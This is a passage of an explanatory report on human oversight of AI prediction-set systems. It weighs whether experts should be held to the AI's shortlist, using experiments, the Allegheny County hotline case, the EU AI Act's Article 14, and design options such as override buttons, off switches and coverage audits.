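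In the game, an action set that omits the best tile is less certain to do harm. The second-best tile may be almost as good, and the player may be able to choose the omitted tile at the next step if it is still burning, but the fire may have spread past it by then.

The result is more notable because the agent was much better than the players, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with a stronger AI usually did worse than the AI alone. Strict action sets probably avoided this because players could choose a tile other than the agent's first choice only if the agent rated it almost as highly.

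The action sets have no guarantee comparable to coverage. They always contain the action the agent ranks highest, but nothing limits how often they omit the best one. Straitouri and colleagues argue that people using the action sets do at least as well on average as either the person or the agent would alone, because ε can be set to give control to either one. This applies only to the best value of ε, which a search may not find, and it doesn't rule out very bad results in individual games. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses would need further work on safety and fairness.

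They also didn't test a lenient version, in which people could choose faded tiles, so the experiment can't show whether enforcing the action sets worked better than only highlighting the same tiles. Other researchers have studied advice that people are free to ignore, without restricting their choices to a set of actions. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, gave simple tips to people managing a virtual kitchen. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom game with 69 participants, who in one version saw a recommended stock order and then made the final decision.

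The mathematical model allows for a person to have information that the agent lacks, and Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked with the patient. In the wildfire game, however, the agent received the complete state of the forest, so players could improve on the agent's choices only by judging the same facts better.

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had people control a simulated lander or a real quadrotor. Only the person knew the goal, so software couldn't simply replace them. Instead, the software discarded actions it rated poorly, then carried out the remaining action closest to the person's command. People with this help did better than people or software alone, though only 12 people played the lander game and four flew the quadrotor.

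As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the wildfire experiment or tested enforced action sets with people in another multi-step task.

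## Whether experts can still catch the AI's errors

A player in the wildfire game who sees a better tile among the faded ones can't choose it, just as an expert whose list omits "bear" can't report a bear. The main objection to strict systems starts from this restriction:

1. To oversee an AI, a person must be able to reject its output when that output is wrong.
2. The output of a strict system is the prediction set, which is wrong when it omits the true label.
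3. The expert has to answer from the set even then.
4. The expert therefore can't correct the system in the cases where its output is wrong.

In a strict system, the expert can correct the AI's ranking within the set but can't choose an answer the set omits. For example, if the classifier ranks dog above bear and the set contains both, the expert can still choose bear. A low α or a harm limit makes omissions rarer, but the expert still can't correct those that remain.

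Defenders of strict systems can reply that being able to reject an output helps only if people use that ability well. In the photograph experiment, people with the "Other" option often chose it even when the list contained the true label, and they were less accurate overall than people who had to choose from the list. Defenders can add that the designer still oversees the system by choosing α and checking the results, and can withdraw it. But the designer judges the system by its average results, so this oversight doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis is missing from the list.

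Much of this disagreement is factual. Critics have to show that r in the break-even condition is high, meaning that experts who are free to leave a list often give the right answer when the list omits it. Defenders have to show that l is high enough to outweigh this, meaning that these experts also miss many right answers by leaving lists that contain them. Defenders also have to show that this stays true after deployment, when cases may no longer resemble those in the test.

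Critics also argue that an expert who can object to the AI's list may be the first to notice that the system has stopped working. This argument doesn't depend on how accurate experts are on average.

### When conditions change after deployment

Suppose a hospital introduces a strict system with 95% coverage, then buys a new scanner whose images confuse the classifier. Coverage falls to 70%, so even the best doctor will be wrong in at least 30% of cases.

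The table compares strict and lenient systems before and after the change. It assumes that doctors who must choose from the list pick the true label 92% of the time when the list contains it. For doctors who are free to leave the list, r is 40% and l is 4%.

| | 95% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the strict system | 87.4% | 64.4% |
| Right answers lost by leaving the list | 3.8% | 2.8% |
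| Right answers rescued by leaving the list | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Accuracy with the lenient system | 85.6% | 73.6% |

The strict system is better than the lenient one if l is above 2.1% before the change, or above 17.1% after it. Only the first condition holds, so enforcement gains 1.8 percentage points in normal conditions and loses 9.2 points in the changed ones. Overall, it is worth having only if fewer than about one case in six arrives under the changed conditions.

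The rates might also change with the scanner. If the new images have a slight tint that misleads the classifier but not the doctors, many of the newly missed cases will be easy for a person. With r at 80%, enforcement would be worthwhile only if l were above 34%. If the new images are simply worse, doctors will struggle too, and the case for letting them choose answers outside the list is weaker.

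Both systems would fail if patients started arriving with a disease that isn't among the possible labels. No prediction set could contain it, and a doctor free to choose any label couldn't select it either.

A strict system also makes the failure hard to see. When a doctor recognises a disease that the list omits, the doctor has to pick something else, and the record doesn't show that the disease was missing. If the hospital later treats its doctors' answers as the true labels, every list will appear to contain the right answer, because the system allowed no others. Measured coverage would be 100% while real coverage was 70%, so recalibrating on these records would make the lists shorter.

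In a lenient system, the hospital could count how often doctors choose an answer outside the list. In the earlier example of such a system, an expert did so in 30 of the 50 cases where the list omitted the true label and in 38 of the 950 where it contained it, or 6.8% of cases overall. If those two rates stayed the same while coverage fell to 70%, the expert would choose an answer outside the list in 20.8% of cases. The hospital would notice this threefold rise within a few hundred patients, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses.

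### How well people catch wrong outputs

The best evidence from real work comes from an accident at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The tool also marks the reports with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as mandatory investigations, which workers can drop only with a supervisor's approval.

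The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases that the workers had sent them, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers' suspicions were sound.

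If the mandatory label had been binding, every family that the tool flagged by mistake would have faced an investigation. Workers spared 43% of those families. But they dropped about a third of all mandatory cases, and the study can't show how many of the children in those cases needed help.

This is good evidence that people can compensate for faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can catch an AI's mistakes in general. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. The workers had heard the call and could open the correct records, so they had information the tool lacked. A classifier that misreads a clear photograph makes a different kind of mistake, because its data was good. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool, and ask whether new staff would do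 as well.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which the AI's suggestions were closer to a prediction set. The researchers asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them third- or fourth-year medical students, to match phrases in medical notes to a catalogue of over 400,000 concepts. For each phrase a participant highlighted, the system listed ten suggestions, and the participant could pick one or search the catalogue. One group got no suggestions. For another, the researchers removed the right answer from some lists. The table shows how often that group searched.

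| Right answer | Searched the catalogue |
|---|---|
| On the list | 17% |
| Missing because the AI hadn't found it | 82% |
| Missing because the researchers had removed it | 73% |

Participants were good at telling when a list was inadequate, but less so when the answer was one they expected the AI to find. When the researchers had removed such an answer from the list, participants recorded the right concept 53% of the time, compared with 76% for people in the other groups. Some chose a similar but wrong concept, such as "ultrasonography" when the note referred to an echocardiogram.

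In this group, the lists omitted the right answer 27% of the time, and participants recovered about half of those cases. By the break-even condition, a strict list would have been more accurate only if l had exceeded about 18%. But when the right answer was on the list, participants chose a listed label 96% of the time, so l was at most 4%. A strict list would have made them much less accurate on this task.

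The task also favours giving people the freedom to answer outside the list. Ten suggestions clearly couldn't cover a catalogue of 400,000 concepts, and the participants could often name the right concept from the note alone. In Babbar and colleagues' trial with small photographs, people who saw misleading lists nearly always chose from them, so r was at most 7%. The results probably differ because of whether people would have known the answer without a list. Noorani and colleagues' 2026 experiment on counting shapes fits this explanation, since people who had already given the right number usually kept it when it was missing from the AI's set.

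Levy and colleagues found more worrying behaviour in the second part of their study, in which the system had already highlighted some phrases and chosen labels for them. The typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Ten people accepted "persistence", which the catalogue defines as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Participants with suggestions also labelled fewer of the phrases that the system had left blank, typically 58%, compared with 74% for people without suggestions. They didn't notice this, and everyone surveyed thought the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to find.

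Participants who were more accurate in the first part were not much better at rejecting wrong labels. One participant with above-average accuracy accepted 58% of the wrong labels, while another with below-average accuracy accepted only 8%. A designer therefore can't assume that the best experts will be the best at catching errors.

The study is less useful for comparing lists with single recommendations, because Levy and colleagues never tested both formats on the same task. Straitouri and colleagues nonetheless cite it as evidence that several suggestions may be better than one.

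### Feeling in control and being in control

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues gives some idea of how people feel when their choices are restricted. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model for the ninth round, the last in which any action could save the drone. Ratings are out of 7.

| Selectable actions | Autonomy | Meaningfulness | Workload | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
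| 1 | 4.17 | 4.72 | 3.10 | 2.9 seconds |
| 2 | 4.81 | 5.18 | 3.26 | 3.6 seconds |
| 4 | 4.82 | 5.27 | 3.42 | 3.5 seconds |
| 6 | 5.05 | 5.43 | 3.50 | 3.6 seconds |

People lost most of their sense of autonomy when their choices fell from two actions to one, since those with two felt nearly as free as those with four. The number of actions made no significant difference to people's reported motivation over the whole experiment, but ten short rounds may be too few to reveal an effect that builds up over months at work.

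This is encouraging for designers, because a strict system that usually offers at least two labels may not demoralise its users. It is less encouraging for oversight, because a doctor who chooses between two wrong diagnoses may feel in control but can't prevent the error. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could use "pseudo-choices" to make people feel autonomous. They cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. People may therefore accept a system that gives them a little control, even if that control is too limited for them to correct its errors.

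The experiment provides little evidence about what people do when the right answer is missing, because this happened only in the tenth round, when even people who could select all six actions couldn't save the drone. After this crash, people limited to one action rated their autonomy at about 3.9, while those with all six rated it at about 4.8, so a visible failure may make a restriction harder to bear.

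### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight for the uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, in fields such as education and employment. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
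- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

A system that never lets anyone answer outside the prediction set seems to conflict with the fourth requirement. Straitouri and colleagues would allow an off switch in extreme circumstances. That might satisfy the fifth requirement, but the fourth applies to any situation, including a routine case in which the set omits the correct diagnosis. The safest design would let someone answer outside the set in a single case.

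That person need not be the one who gives the answer. Article 14 refers to the people to whom oversight is assigned, so a hospital could restrict its junior staff to the list and let a senior doctor lift the restriction on request. The article also doesn't specify how easy an override has to be. Requiring a form or a supervisor's approval, as in Allegheny County, might be acceptable, but it would be hard to call the oversight effective if almost nobody got past that requirement. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves a provider some room to argue that unrestricted overrides would make a particular system less safe, but the provider would need evidence that l exceeds the break-even value for the people and cases in question.

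The provider would also have to tell overseers how the lists fail. A stated coverage of 95% isn't enough if coverage is 99% for common diseases and 60% for rare ones.

Article 14 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. A strict shortlist of faces would defeat this safeguard, because both checkers would have to pick a stranger if the person in the picture isn't in the database.

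None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the law firm Garrigues, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Article 14 is in the second section of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the delay covers the first three sections. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

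### Letting experts report a missing answer

The simplest remedy is a "none of these" button. If pressing it opens the full list of labels, the system becomes lenient, like the version in the photograph experiment, with the same risk that people will reject lists that contain the correct label.

A designer could instead have the button record the complaint but still require an answer from the list. Accuracy would stay the same as in the strict system, but the hospital with the new scanner would see complaints rise as coverage fell. This would reveal hidden failures without helping the patient whose diagnosis is missing from the list. A third option is to send the case to a second expert who sees every label. If experts press the button as often as they left the list in the earlier example, the second expert would review 68 of every 1,000 cases, and the list would omit the true label in 30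 of those 68.

A button for rejecting the list should be worded so that experts can say the answer isn't there without claiming that no answer exists. The system that Levy and colleagues tested let people mark a phrase as having no matching concept in the catalogue. When the researchers had removed the right answer from the list, participants used this option 6% of the time on average, although a search could have found the match.

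Levy and colleagues also suggest planting errors and alerting people who accept them. With a strict system, a designer could add practice cases whose true label is missing from the list and count how many experts press the button. This would measure how well experts notice omissions, without putting patients at risk.

### Switching the system off

An off switch is better suited to a system that has broken down than to one that makes occasional mistakes. With 95% coverage, as the designer promised, the lists will omit the correct answer in about one case in 20. With 70% coverage, they will omit it in about six. Suppose an expert recognised every omission and switched the system off after five in 20 cases. The expert would switch it off by mistake only 0.3% of the time if coverage were still 95%, and would catch a fall to 70% about three-quarters of the time.

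Real experts won't recognise every omission, and they may not connect the ones they do. The call workers in Allegheny County compensated for wrong scores case by case, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' account suggests that the workers didn't detect the underlying fault. The researchers suspect that workers might have found it if the tool had shown the data behind each score. A record of complaints from all the experts would be more reliable than one person's impression, and it could trigger the switch automatically.

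### Asking for an unaided answer first

The system could ask experts for their own answer before showing them the prediction set. If that answer was not in the set, the case could go to a second expert. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the set omitted the true label for 40 photographs that experts got right alone. This procedure would flag all 40. It would also flag photographs on which the expert's own answer was wrong and outside the set. Experts gave 230 wrong answers alone, so the second expert would review at most 270 cases.

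Unaided answers also let the designer measure how often the system rules out an expert's correct answer, which is the quantity that a harm limit controls. But experts would have to do the whole task before getting any help, which loses much of the time a list can save. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the median time to label a phrase was 6 seconds without suggestions and 3 seconds with them. Asking for an unaided answer makes most sense when mistakes have serious consequences and there are few cases.

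### Leaving some cases unrestricted

A version that lowers accuracy less would let experts answer a small, randomly chosen share of cases without a list. If experts are 10 percentage points less accurate without lists, removing the list from one case in 20 lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point.

In return, the designer gets answers that the AI hasn't influenced. Once the true labels are known, the designer can compare accuracy with and without the prediction sets to find out whether the strict system still helps. Even before then, the designer can check how often the unaided answers fall outside the sets that the system would have offered. A sudden rise would suggest that the experts or the classifier had become worse, but it wouldn't show which.

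Unrestricted cases would also keep experts in practice and give new staff some of the experience that may have helped the call workers. They would provide cleaner data for training the next classifier, too. Levy and colleagues worry that a model trained on answers shaped by its own suggestions will become more confident in its mistakes. This risk is greater in a strict system, because experts can never choose an answer the model left out.

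Random selection matters because experts who could choose which cases to answer without a list would probably pick those they found easy or those whose lists they distrusted. The results would then be weak evidence about the other cases.

### Monitoring coverage

The most direct check is to take a random sample of cases, establish the true labels independently, and count how many sets omitted them. A small audit can detect a large fall in coverage, but smaller falls require larger audits. Suppose a hospital audits 50 cases and raises an alarm if seven or more sets omit the true label. If coverage is still the 95% the designer promised, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If coverage has fallen to 70%, an alarm is almost certain. If it has fallen only to 90%, which doubles the rate of omissions, the chance of an alarm is just 23%.

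True labels are hard to get because they have to come from outside the system, for example from a laboratory test or from specialists who haven't seen the list. A hospital can't simply use the test results it already has, because those results often come from patients whose diagnosis was in doubt.

Set sizes are available immediately and need no labels, but they are a poor substitute for checking whether the sets contain the right answer. If a new scanner makes the classifier less certain, the sets will change in size and somebody may notice. But the sets may look normal if the scanner makes the classifier confidently wrong, and then only an expert's complaint or an audit would reveal that the right answers are missing.
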